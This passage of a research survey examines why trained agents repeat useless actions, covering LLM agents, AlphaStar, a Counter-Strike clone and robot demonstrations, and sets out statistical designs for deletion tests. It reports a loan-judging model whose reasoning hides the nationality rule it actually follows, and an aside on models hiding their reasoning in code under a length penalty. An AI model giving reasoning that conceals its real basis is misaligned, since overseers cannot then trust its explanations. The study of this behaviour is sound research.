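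Failed retries were also PABU's most common redundant action, but copying may not have caused them. PABU is built on a larger model than any Gumaan tested, and its summary may have omitted the failure. Gumaan's results come from small models, so they also do not show how strongly current frontier models copy their own mistakes.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied somewhat larger models over whole tasks. When these models wrote a reply, they paid particular attention to words at the same position in their earlier replies, as someone filling in a form might glance at the previous one. The longer the record, the more attention they gave to their own replies. The table gives average scores over eight simulated environments with different amounts of history:

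| Model | Full history | Last six exchanges | History cut to one exchange whenever it reaches twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Forgetting helped on average. This can be consistent with PABU's failures, because an agent needs to remember what it has learned about the world but can do so without rereading the wording of everything it did. Discarding history can also remove useful information. In the household tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with its full history and 54.5 with the periodic cuts. Wan and colleagues measured scores and attention but did not count copied actions, so their results support the copying explanation but do not establish it.

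Examples from other tasks can make an agent more efficient. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-4o complete records of solved tasks before asking it to handle everyday chores such as sending payments and email through simulated apps:

| Examples in the prompt | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 21.9 |
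| One, written by hand | 50.6% | 14.6 |
| One, chosen at random from the agent's own successes | 58.9% | 14.8 |
| One, chosen for similarity to the new task | 64.0% | 13.4 |
| Two, chosen to complement each other | 65.8% | 11.5 |

The agent took about half as many steps with two well-chosen examples as with none, so the examples saved far more steps than any needless ones it copied from them. It may still have copied some, since the examples were recorded solutions that only had to work and could contain detours. Gupta and colleagues counted total steps but did not track which ones came from the examples.

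### How much of this comes from imitation?

Imitating expert play probably doesn't cause most of the wasted actions in ALFWorld. Qwen3-8B, which had never trained on the tasks, wasted the largest share of its actions, and LAMB, which had imitated experts, wasted the smallest. The two also differed in memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. A test like the one Guo and colleagues ran on robot pauses would also need the rate of redundant actions in the expert demonstrations.

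Coding agents may write test files partly because they imitate their training data, which includes a great deal of code by people who test their work. Imitation alone doesn't explain why the rates at which major models wrote test files ranged from 2.4% to 98.6%, since all of them were trained on such code. Later training presumably accounts for much of that difference. Some of the testing also comes from following instructions, because the standard prompt in the experiments of Chen and colleagues included the advice "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust."

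The coding records that Xiao and colleagues inspected contain signs of a learned routine. Nearly all of them began with a list of every file in the project. When the researchers gave agents a tool for erasing old text and told them to use it, the agents often carried on with the repair instead. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet did so even after being told to use only that tool. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized the standard procedure for repairing software. This is plausible, but a few examples can't rule out other reasons for ignoring the instruction.

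The best evidence for imitation comes from reasoning text. Zhao and colleagues changed the solutions that a model learned from, and the model then wrote a third less without losing accuracy. This shows that training examples can control how much a model writes, but the original excess could have come from human solutions, text from other models or habits left over from reward training.

None of these experiments adds a known needless step to some of the examples and then counts how often the model repeats it, and such experiments seem to be rare for language model agents. One could take a set of solved household tasks and add a second look at an empty drawer to none, half or all of them, leaving everything else the same. A model trained on these examples and sampling its actions should take the second look about as often as it appears in the examples, if the model behaves as the cloning loss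 predicts. A model that only reads the examples in its prompt might do the same, or it might drop the step as soon as one example shows success without it, as most of the children did with the useless door.

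## What reward training removes and what it leaves

The penalized-reward formula predicts that reward training removes only some of the habits an agent copied during an earlier imitation stage. Habits that lower the reward fade, while those that don't lower it stay. If so, useless actions would be a problem for reward-trained agents as well as pure clones. The best-known case to compare with this prediction is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. An outside critic argued that it had copied a useless human habit and couldn't unlearn it.

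### AlphaStar's two stages

In StarCraft II, both players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, so speed matters. Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). Professionals reach several hundred APM, although many of their actions are spam clicks.

AlphaStar first learned to predict human players' actions from replays of past games. The resulting agent already beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. Copies of it then played one another in a league for 14 days, while reward training reinforced the behavior that won games. In December 2018, agents from the league beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by five games to none each.

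DeepMind's January announcement of these matches, *AlphaStar* (2019), gave mean rates of 277 actions per minute for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It attributed AlphaStar's low rate partly to learning from human replays. Five days later, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

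DeepMind limited these bursts of actions, based on statistics from human players. An agent could average up to 600 actions per minute over five seconds, but only 300 over a full minute, and the software dropped any actions beyond that. AlphaStar could therefore save its actions for a battle.

### The argument about spam clicks

Aleksi Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar had learned spam clicking from the replays and could not unlearn it. In Boing Boing's summary, this forced DeepMind to loosen the speed limit, and the agent then developed strategies that depended on bursts of superhuman speed. A commenter on Boing Boing's *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* pointed out that Pietikäinen had labeled some of this "pure speculation".

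Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project at DeepMind, confirmed the habit after the matches. He said the agents often spammed move commands, flickered the camera early in the game and fussed over workers that were already mining, and he thought imitation might be the cause. Pietikäinen inferred that the habit had resisted training and that DeepMind had chosen the limits to allow for it, but DeepMind did not say either.

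Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, compared each player's fastest five seconds in the second game between AlphaStar and MaNa. MaNa reached 615 actions per minute (APM) and AlphaStar reached 495. MaNa's peak came early in the game and consisted mostly of alternately selecting the workers and the main building without giving either an order, while AlphaStar's came in battle and consisted mostly of precise combat orders. Over the five games, Korzekwa found 14 cases in which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds of combat, with no spam clicking. Korzekwa could not confidently identify any professional who had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat without spurious or economic commands adding to the count.

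The bursts were therefore not spam. Pietikäinen could still be right about why the limits were loose, since an agent can use a loose limit for something other than its original purpose. But the bursts are evidence against the claim that AlphaStar could not stop spamming, because it seems to have stopped in the fights that decided games. It probably didn't copy this from people, whose fastest combat peaks tended to include spam clicks.

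The penalized-reward formula may explain this. In a quiet minute, a spam click doesn't reduce the reward, because the agent would not otherwise use that part of its allowance. In a battle, it can displace an order that would have saved a unit. Reward training therefore gave the agent an incentive to drop the habit only in battle.

### Would a small cost per click have been enough?

One reply to Pietikäinen was that DeepMind could easily have removed spam clicks if they were causing trouble. It could have subtracted a tiny amount of reward for every click, or rerun the human replays and deleted clicks that made no difference to the game, such as a second order to walk to the same spot or an order that the player replaced before the unit had moved.

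Filtering the replays addresses the source of the habit, but it can also remove useful actions that only gather information. Moving the camera doesn't change the game state, so a filter that kept only actions that change it would delete useful camera movements along with needless ones.

Whether a tiny deduction from the reward for each click would work depends on the penalty strength $\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 0.001$ and, as in the later version of AlphaStar, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Deducting 0.0001 per click would lower the odds of each spam click by only about 10%. Deducting 0.003 would lower them by 95%, but it would also discourage any useful click that raised the chance of winning by less than 0.15 percentage points. A game contains thousands of actions, and many of them may contribute less than that. A suitable deduction may exist, but finding it could take some tuning.

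Removing the penalty for departing from human play would have been another option, but it would have made the agents much weaker. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared several uses of human data in a simplified version of the training. The clone alone had a rating of 936 (higher is stronger). Reward training that started from the clone raised this to 1,020, and adding the penalty raised it to 1,400. The penalty kept the agents trying human strategies that they would otherwise have abandoned. But it applied to any departure from human play, so it would have preserved harmless clicks along with good strategies.

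### Tighter limits in the later version

The October 2019 version of AlphaStar, described by Vinyals and colleagues, saw the game through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. The January limit was 50. The two are not directly comparable, because DeepMind now counted camera movements as actions, and the word "non-duplicate" suggests that it did not count repeated commands.

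This version averaged between 200 and 259 APM, depending on which of the game's three races it played, compared with 234 to 317 for people. It still ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues also ran the clone against itself under different limits, before any reward training, and found that the limit they had chosen did not hurt its play. The clone should have had all the human clicking habits, so this result is evidence against the idea that spam clicks made a strict limit unworkable. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the limit did not count duplicate actions, which are the simplest kind of spam.

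In reward training, agents were weaker when the limits on how often they could act were much tighter, and also when they were looser. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents with looser limits spent more effort refining their control of individual units and less learning varied strategies.

These results do not show whether the final agent still spammed in quiet periods. DeepMind released replays of online games played by the clone, a half-trained agent and the final agent. Counting each agent's ineffective clicks separately for battles and quiet periods would test the explanation. If the explanation is right, training should reduce spam in battles and change it much less in quiet periods.

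### A Counter-Strike agent without a reward stage

*Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (Pearce and Zhu, 2021) describes an agent that learned to play a popular shooting game by cloning alone, first from 95 hours of strangers' play on public servers and then from about three hours of play by one strong player. The agent sometimes pauses in the middle of a turn, as a person does when the mouse reaches the edge of its pad. The pause is a clear case of a vestigial action, because the agent has no mouse or pad.

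The version trained only on the public games also sometimes fired at chickens and "bunnyhopped" (jumped repeatedly while running). Shooting chickens doesn't help win the game, and the players who did it presumably did it for fun. Bunnyhopping may be useful, since skilled players can use it to keep up their speed.

How the agent chose its actions affected which of these habits could appear. It always took the most likely movement, but Pearce and Zhu had it sample firing, jumping and reloading because these actions rarely had a probability above one half at any given moment. If it had also taken the most likely option for firing, it would almost never have shot at chickens or enemies.

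Further imitation replaced some habits with others. Pearce and Zhu measured how far the agent's use of the map differed from that of its demonstrators, with lower numbers meaning a closer match. After the second stage of training, which used the strong player's demonstrations, the distance from the public players rose from 0.447 to 0.941 and the distance from the strong player fell from 0.533 to 0.349. The agent had adopted the strong player's routes, including any pointless detours in them.

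Pearce and Zhu did not count the pauses or train the agent further with a reward, so we can't tell from the contrast with AlphaStar how many habits reward training would have removed.

### Superstition without a demonstrator

Reward training can also create useless actions. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained networks from scratch on games with misleading rewards. In one game, Invest, the player collects a few coins and can hand points to three bankers, who disappear and later return with more. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red banker turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue banker turns 5 into 10 after 90. The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible.

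All five trained networks used only the green banker. After investing, each ran to a corner on the far right of the board and waited, then ran back to reinvest when the banker returned. Some always chose the top corner and others the bottom one. The corner has no effect on the payout, and the trip back delays the next investment. If the trip back took 15 steps, each cycle would last 45 steps instead of 30, so the agent would earn a third less from this banker.

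Bontrager and colleagues explain the behavior much as Skinner explained that of his pigeons. The network happened to be in the corner when an early payout arrived, and training then reinforced going there. But they also noticed that the run to the corner took as long as the payout did to arrive. The run may therefore have worked as a clock, with the network's position indicating how soon the points were due. They suggest that on a larger board the agent might have learned to use the slower bankers as well.

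If the run served as a clock, it helped the network connect an immediate loss of 3 points with a gain 30 steps later, and it would be vestigial or still useful rather than superstitious. All five networks ran to the far right, which fits this explanation better than pure accident, much as the similar movements of Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons were evidence against accidental reward. Training new networks with a visible timer in the game would test this. If they waited beside the banker, the original run was probably a way of keeping time.

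In both cases, the run lowered the score, and training did not remove it. Reward training can favor a higher-scoring alternative only if the agent tries it often enough for the difference in score to affect training, and these networks had settled into a routine that already earned reward.

### Reasoning text left over from training

The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) proposes that much of the reasoning text that reward-trained language models write is left over from training and no longer helps them reach their answers.

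Under the proposed mechanism, training strengthens text that accompanied high scores, whether or not it caused them. Suppose a model judges loan applications and writes "only a small deficit" in 60% of its correct runs and 40% of its wrong ones, because it tends to write this when it is already leaning toward the right answer. Deleting the phrase would change no answers, but training would still make it more common. Once the model is almost always right, few wrong runs remain for comparison, so training stops changing how often the phrase appears, and it stays. This case differs from the tap on the lid, which was unrelated to success.

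The essay tests the idea on a model from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to judge loan applications, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. On 2,000 new applications it followed this rule 99.5% of the time, but its reasoning text never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications that were identical except for nationality, the reasoning text described a yearly shortfall of \$1,090 as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American.

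For the essay, Arditi made the trained model give its recommendation at once, without any reasoning text. Arditi and colleagues had already run a different test, in which they kept the text but switched the applicant's nationality, and Arditi later varied it:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Model writes its reasoning, then answers | 99.5% of answers follow the rule |
| Model answers at once, original prompt | 73.6% follow the rule |
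| Model answers at once, prompt asks only for a recommendation | 81.3% follow the rule |
| Nationality switched, full reasoning text kept | About 85% of answers stay the same |
| Nationality switched, full text kept, model may add to it | 75% stay the same |
| Nationality switched, first half of the text kept, model writes the rest | About 37% stay the same |

The essay concludes that the text is vestigial because the model can usually apply the rule without it. It attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar demand for an immediate answer. This probably explains some of the loss, since accuracy recovered by almost eight percentage points when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning.

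The simpler interpretation is that the text still helped the model answer correctly. Even with the better prompt, the share of wrong answers rose from one in 200 to almost one in five. Half of the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would have followed the rule 50% of the time. With the better prompt, the model kept only about 63% of its advantage over guessing, and with the original prompt it kept 48%. The removal test's $\Delta$ was between 0.18 and 0.26. The text would count as useless only if the unfamiliar format caused the entire drop in accuracy, and the experiment did not establish that.

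The tests with switched nationality support the same conclusion. When the text favored one answer and the applicant's nationality called for the other, the model usually followed the text, even though Arditi and colleagues had used only texts that didn't mention nationality. Readers of the study objected that the text often ends by almost stating the verdict, so the model may only be copying the last sentence. They also objected that the model may have settled on the verdict before writing anything and then used the text as a record of it. They added that longer or more varied training might remove this reliance on the text. The last row of the table supports part of this, because a model that had to write half of the text itself usually switched to the answer that fitted the new nationality.

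Together, the results suggest that the text carried forward a decision that the model could often, but not always, make without it. "Partly redundant" describes this better than "vestigial". Training also rewarded the model with up to half a point, out of a maximum of three, for putting its reasoning in a marked section. This is an obvious reason for the section to persist, whether or not its contents were useful.

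The loan rule is also far simpler than most tasks people use reasoning models for. No model is likely to produce a 20-line proof in a single step. The essay predicts leftover text there too, with the model writing out all 20 steps when it needs to write only a few.

### Charging for length

One commenter on the essay doubted that useless text would survive training that penalized length, and noted that R1, a reasoning model trained without such a penalty, writes far more than it seems to need. The author agreed that a penalty would probably work, and predicted that the loan model would end up writing no reasoning at all. But the author advised against a penalty, because a model pushed to be brief might learn to write its reasoning in a code that people can't read. Leftover text can also be informative, because it hints at how the model once approached the task.

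The loan figures allow a rough estimate of the penalty needed. A correct recommendation earned 2 reward points, and the text was about 300 tokens long. With the better prompt, answering immediately lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, a loss of about 0.36 reward points per application. Ignoring the reward for the marked section, dropping the text would increase total reward only if the penalty exceeded about 0.0012 points per token. With the original prompt, the threshold would be about 0.0017.

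These thresholds would fall during training, because a model that often answered briefly would practice applying the rule without the text. Its accuracy would probably recover, and a smaller penalty would then be enough to keep the text from returning. A length penalty can therefore make text unnecessary as well as remove it. Even if the loan model learned to answer correctly with no reasoning, its earlier reasoning might have been useful.

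## Testing whether an action has an effect

To test whether a policy needs a particular action, researchers can list the actions that recur and pick one to remove. They can run the policy with and without that action from the same starting conditions, and compare success, resource use and rare failures. They can then trace the action to the demonstrations the policy learned it from.

### Choosing an action and removing it

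A simple rule can list the actions that may have no effect. Chen and colleagues, who study idling robots, flag every stretch longer than a set number of steps in which the joints move less than a set amount per step. For agents that call software tools, *CARE-PO* (2026) looks for calls that return nothing new or repeat an earlier call. In 83% of 221 runs by two language models, at least one call could be removed or merged with an adjacent call without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. These calls are only candidates, because the agent might not have found the answer without them.

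The description of each candidate action should include the circumstances in which it occurs. In Guo and colleagues' recordings of nut placing, inexperienced operators regrasped the nut in 19 of 100 demonstrations, and in about seven of those they had lost their grip first. The action to test is therefore regrasping a nut that is still in the hand.

The experimenter can skip the action or replace it with a wait of the same length. Skipping the tap on the lid also changes the timing of everything after it, whereas waiting isolates the tap's effect. Later steps must still work, as in the earlier example of the pen. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one such safeguard for tool-using agents, which rejects any deletion that would leave a name in the final answer without a source. The action must also stay blocked for the whole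 run, because a robot that finds the lid untapped may tap it a moment later.

### Matching the runs

A policy that samples its actions can succeed and fail from the same starting scene. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect while testing a program that takes over from a stalled robot. In a simulated hammering task, the program turned 63.5% of failures into successes, but simply rerunning the policy from the same scenes turned 43.2% into successes. So someone who deletes the tap from a failed run and then sees the box open has learned very little about the tap's effect. A plain rerun is a good third condition because it measures how often results change without any intervention.

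Both conditions should run in the same session. Sheng and colleagues launched identical code on the same scenes eleven times, and the unaided policy's success rate in the hammering task varied by 14.5 percentage points. That is more than sampling alone would explain, and they did not find the cause.

In simulation, the experimenter can also give both runs the same random numbers. When Sheng and colleagues did this without any intervention, three repeats of 100 scenes matched every time. Runs with and without the tap would then be identical up to the first tap, and scenes in which the robot never taps would add no noise. For real robots, the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends lining up the objects with an overlaid camera image and alternating between the two conditions.

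Two runs with the same episode number may not start from the same scene. Some simulators run several episodes in parallel, and one that ends early can change which scenes come next. Islam (2026), in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, reproduced this with simple stand-in controllers. Four episodes that should have started from scenes 4, 5, 6 and 7 started from 20, 5, 22 and 7. This is a particular risk when testing whether an action has an effect, because deleting a useless action tends to end the run sooner. Recording the actual starting scene of every run and matching runs by scene avoids the problem.

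### How many runs

Let $p$ be the success rate and $\delta$ the change to detect. With independent runs, each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size $\delta$ (80% power). For a policy that succeeds 72% of the time, detecting a change of two percentage points takes $7.84 \times 0.4032 / 0.0004$, or about 7,900 runs per condition. With 500 runs per condition, the test can reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more, and with 100 runs, about 18 or more.

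Matched runs need fewer because scenes that are always easy or always hard no longer blur the comparison. What counts is the share of pairs in which one run succeeds and the other fails, $\pi_d$. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives the number of pairs as

$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\pi_d} + 0.84\sqrt{\pi_d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For the same two-point change, this gives:

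| Pairs that end differently | Pairs needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (matching has no benefit) | 7,900 | 15,800 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Matching the scene alone may not save many runs. Sheng and colleagues' rerun figures imply that two plain runs from the same scene ended differently in 26% to 40% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 45% to 50% for unrelated runs. At those rates, matching would reduce the number of runs needed by between a fifth and a half.

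Language models often agree on which questions are hard, which makes matching more valuable. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that matching cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard. Kotawala also warns against a common shortcut, which takes the sample size from a calculator for independent runs and multiplies it by one minus the correlation between the two models' results. With several popular calculators, this gives about half the number of questions needed. For success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 instead of 1,028.

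Checking the results every few runs and stopping at the first significant difference produces too many false alarms. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offer sequential tests that allow repeated checks and stop once the evidence is sufficient. These tests stop soonest when the difference is large, so they can identify an essential action in few runs but save few runs when the action has no effect.

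Testing many actions creates a similar problem. If a policy has 20 useless actions and an experimenter tests each independently at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter.

An action's effect on run time is easier to measure than its effect on success, because each run gives an exact duration but only a yes or no for success. A hundred runs are enough to estimate the average duration to within about a fifth of a standard deviation. An experimenter may therefore know quite precisely how much time the tap adds long before knowing whether it affects success.

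### When the test finds no difference

Suppose the robot opens the box in 360 of 500 runs with the tap and 355 of 500 without it. The one-point difference is far from statistically significant. But the 90% interval for the effect of removing the tap runs from a 5.7-point drop in the success rate to a 3.7-point rise, so the tap could still prevent about one failure in every 18 runs. A small enough experiment will show "no significant difference" for almost any action.

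To support the claim that an action is useless, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They choose in advance the largest effect they are willing to ignore, called the margin, and declare equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies within that margin in both directions. If the tap has no effect, the test needs about 1,400 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of five percentage points, and about 8,600 with a margin of two. If the runs are matched and 10% of pairs end differently, the two-point margin requires about 2,100 pairs.

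Sheng and colleagues used a five-point margin to compare their learned program with a simple script that moved the arm back to an earlier position. The two raised success in the hammering task by similar amounts. The researchers calculated the difference in two ways for each of two rounds of testing, and only one of the four intervals fell inside the margin. They therefore reported detecting no difference rather than claiming that the two were equivalent. By the same standard, the coding-agent study's interval for GPT-5.2, from −2.8 to +2.8 points, would support equivalence with a five-point margin but not with a two-point one.

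Someone who wants to delete an action usually only needs to check that performance would not get worse, so a one-sided test is enough. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses such a test to find how little communication a team of robots needs. A policy passes if matched runs show that it is at most five points worse than one with full information. Even 3,000 pairs with no differences could not rule out a loss of 0.23 points, after correcting for 25 comparisons. That loss would be negligible for opening boxes but not for avoiding collisions.

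### How a careful test can give the wrong verdict

Removing one safeguard may have little visible effect if another catches most of the same failures. Suppose a robot packs parts, 10% of which are faulty. It looks at each part and then weighs it, and each check independently catches 90% of the faults. With both checks, 0.1% of packed parts are faulty, compared with 1% with either check alone and 10% with neither. In a test of 100 runs, removing one check would probably cause no more than one extra failure, so an experimenter who tested the checks separately might discard both.

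Testing every pair of candidate actions would catch effects that don't appear when each action is deleted alone, but 20 candidates make 190 pairs. It is quicker to delete all the candidates at once and, if the success rate falls, split the group in half and test each half the same way. This can still miss effects that cancel out, where one deletion helps as much as another hurts.

The driver's mirror check prevents a collision on one trip in a thousand. For a policy that completes 72% of its trips, detecting a change of 0.1 points in overall success would take about 3.2 million independent runs per condition. Counting collisions in matched runs, with and without the check, takes far fewer. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses an exact test for matched runs that considers only pairs with different results. If six pairs differ and the collision always comes in the run without the check, the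 p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^6 = 0.031$, which is significant. With five such pairs it would be 0.063. An 80% chance of getting at least six requires about 8,000 pairs of runs. It is better still to put a car in the blind spot in every run, so that a few dozen pairs should be enough, and then estimate how often that situation arises on the road.

Deleting an action can also make it look essential when it is useless. Suppose the robot tapped the lid in every demonstration and always began lifting with its hand where the last tap had left it. If the experimenter deletes the taps, the policy has to lift from an unfamiliar position, and the robot fumbles. Success might fall from 90% to 40% even though the taps do nothing to the box. Moving the hand to the usual position without touching the lid would show whether the policy needs the tap itself or only the position. The experimenter could also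 cut the taps from the demonstrations and train a new policy. If the new policy succeeds 90% of the time, the task doesn't require tapping, although the old policy still depends on it.

An action can seem to have no effect because the test leaves out the people it helps. In a simulation with no other traffic, a car reaches its destination just as often without signaling its turns. The benefit of signaling appears only if the simulation includes other drivers who respond to the signal and the experimenter counts their collisions too. Similarly, a software agent's note explaining a change may do nothing for the current repair but save the next programmer an hour.

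Cutting an action from demonstrations because the demonstrator didn't need it can remove information that the policy does need. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes a task in which a robot had to pick up a block outside its camera's initial view, using the nearer hand. Operators who already knew the block's position had no need to make the robot lean over and look, so they reached for it directly. Policies trained on those demonstrations chose the correct hand in 50% to 53% of 30 trials, no better than guessing, because they could only locate the block by looking first. When the demonstrations included leaning over to look, the policy chose correctly every time, and its success at moving the block rose from 40% or less to 60%.

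### Planting a useless action

When an action comes from ordinary recordings, nobody knows in advance whether it has an effect. The strongest design avoids this problem by adding an action known to be useless, such as a tap on a lid that has no latch. The experimenter adds the tap to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of otherwise identical demonstrations, chosen at random, then trains several policies on each version of the dataset and counts how often they tap. Random assignment keeps the tap from being correlated with a more skilled operator or an easier scene. The 0% version shows how often the tap detector reports taps that didn't happen.

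If the cloning loss determines how often the policy taps, a policy that samples its actions should tap about as often as the demonstrators did, at every share of demonstrations that include a tap. A policy that always takes the most likely action should switch from never tapping to always tapping when that share passes roughly 50%. Removing the tap from the trained policy's runs would then test whether it is useless to the clone too. The same design could create a vestigial action if the lid had a latch that a tap released during the first stage of training, and the experimenter removed the latch before the second.

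The Maniformer team used a similar design. They added pauses and detours to 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of 100 demonstrations and fine-tuned π0.5 on each resulting dataset. The policies reproduced about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk, a measure of how abruptly a movement changes. With detours in 80% of the demonstrations, the robot took 29% longer.

This is the most direct evidence that needless movement in demonstrations causes needless movement in the policy, because the experimenters controlled the amount in the demonstrations. But path length doesn't measure how often a policy performs the planted action. If 80% of demonstrations contain a detour, a policy could keep 90% of the average extra length either by taking the full detour in 72% of runs or by taking a detour 72% as long in every run. The first policy would be copying the mix of demonstrations with and without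 detours, as expected from the loss for a sampling policy, and the second would be averaging them. Counting the detours would distinguish the two.

An earlier experiment shows why the planted action must be harmless. *Extraneousness-Aware Imitation Learning* inserted detours at random moments in demonstrations of three simulated tasks, where they made up 25% to 31% of the frames. Policies trained on clean demonstrations always succeeded, but policies trained on the altered ones by ordinary behavioral cloning succeeded in 77%, 66% and 55% of runs. The paper doesn't report how often these policies repeated the detours. Because the detours began at random, the demonstrations paired similar scenes with conflicting actions, which may have made the policies less reliable even where they made no detour. A tap at a fixed point would avoid that problem.

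Neither experiment measured how often a clone repeats a particular useless action as the share of demonstrations containing it changes. This would be fairly easy to measure in simulation. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) introduces a set of robot tasks with programmed demonstrators that mimic key properties of human ones, and a researcher could add a useless action, such as a tap, to such a program.

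### Tracing an action to its demonstrations

If nobody planted the action in the demonstrations, researchers can retrain the policy without the demonstrations they suspect of causing it and see whether the action disappears. *TUCO* (2026), which presents a method for selecting simulated demonstrations, notes that repeating this for every demonstration takes a lot of compute. *Data attribution* methods therefore estimate the result without retraining, by calculating how the trained network would change if one example had slightly more weight in training.

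Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, define the influence of a demonstrated step $(s, a)$ on an action $a'$ that the policy took in situation $s'$ as

$$\Psi = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s, a).$$

$\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $\ell$ the loss on the demonstrated step, and $H$ the curvature of the total loss. A positive value means that giving the demonstrated step more weight in training would make the policy's action more likely. For the tap on the lid, demonstrated taps should have the highest values.

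Tracing the tap to its source doesn't show whether the tap affects success. CUPID estimates each demonstration's effect on the success rate by adding up its influences over whole runs, counting successful runs as positive and failed ones as negative. If two demonstrations differ only in a useless tap, they should have very different influences on tapping but the same effect on success.

In one test, a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and pulling it out horizontally failed if another book lay on top. The training data showed horizontal pulls more often against a white background. The policy learned this association and succeeded in 44% of runs. A policy retrained on demonstrations selected by CUPID succeeded in 84%. The classifier that Chen and colleagues use to filter demonstrations did worse, apparently because it learned to recognize the stacked book present in the failures instead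 of the background that had caused them. Each success rate comes from only 25 runs, but the example illustrates the difference between finding what accompanies failures and estimating what causes them.

Influence scores work less well for common habits. If 40 of 50 demonstrations contain a tap, removing one of the 40 lowers the share only from 80% to 79.6%, so no single demonstration is responsible for the habit. Adding up 40 small estimates may not predict the effect of removing all 40, because the method ignores interactions between demonstrations. The scores are most useful for choosing a group of demonstrations to remove. Retraining without that group then tests the estimate. The scores cover only the data the researchers analyze, so they would miss a habit that a robot policy acquired in earlier training on other recordings.

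### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, as Sobol Mark and colleagues did with their button-pressing robot. Training a classifier on the activations might show that a policy represents whether the lid has a latch, but it would not show that the latch affects the tapping, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

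Changing the activations is a stronger test. If altering the representation of the latch makes the robot stop tapping, the representation influences the tap. Researchers still need behavioral tests to show that the tap is useless, because they must check that the box opens at the usual rate without it. Activations could help them choose those tests. If a driving policy's mirror check coincided with a representation of a car in the blind spot, researchers could search recordings for moments when that representation was active and run the deletion test there.

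## What useless actions reveal about goals

Suppose deletion tests have shown that the tap on the lid does nothing, and the robot still taps. The tapping alone does not show either that the robot wants to tap or that it wants nothing and merely repeats itself, because several different kinds of agent would tap.

### Four readings of the same tap

The robot may have no goal beyond matching its demonstrator. This is the simplest explanation for a policy trained only by behavior cloning, since the loss alone accounts for the tap. Language models can do something similar from examples in a prompt. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluated an expression. When the expression was 6 + 2, Gopher tended to ask a needless question first, such as "What's 6?"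 The prompt said to give the answer once all the values were known, but every example included questions.

The robot may instead want the box open and have a *mistaken belief* that tapping helps. This is most plausible if the robot predicts consequences but has never seen anyone open the box without tapping. It then has no evidence that an untapped box opens, so tapping is a sensible precaution. Some researchers explain children's overimitation the same way. But a ritual doesn't prove such a belief, since Killeen's pigeons could usually tell whether they had turned off a light.

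The tap could also be a *valued action*, one the agent pursues for its own sake. Training can reward an action directly, as it did when the loan model earned points for putting its reasoning in a marked section. An agent that valued tapping should make an extra effort to tap, even on a box it has no reason to open.

Finally, the tap may be a *low-effort habit*. The agent's goal is to open the box, which does not require the tap, but the sight of a closed lid triggers it and the agent would gain almost nothing by leaving it out. AlphaStar best supports this reading, because it seems to have spammed commands in quiet moments and stopped in the battles that decided games.

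### Making the outcome worthless

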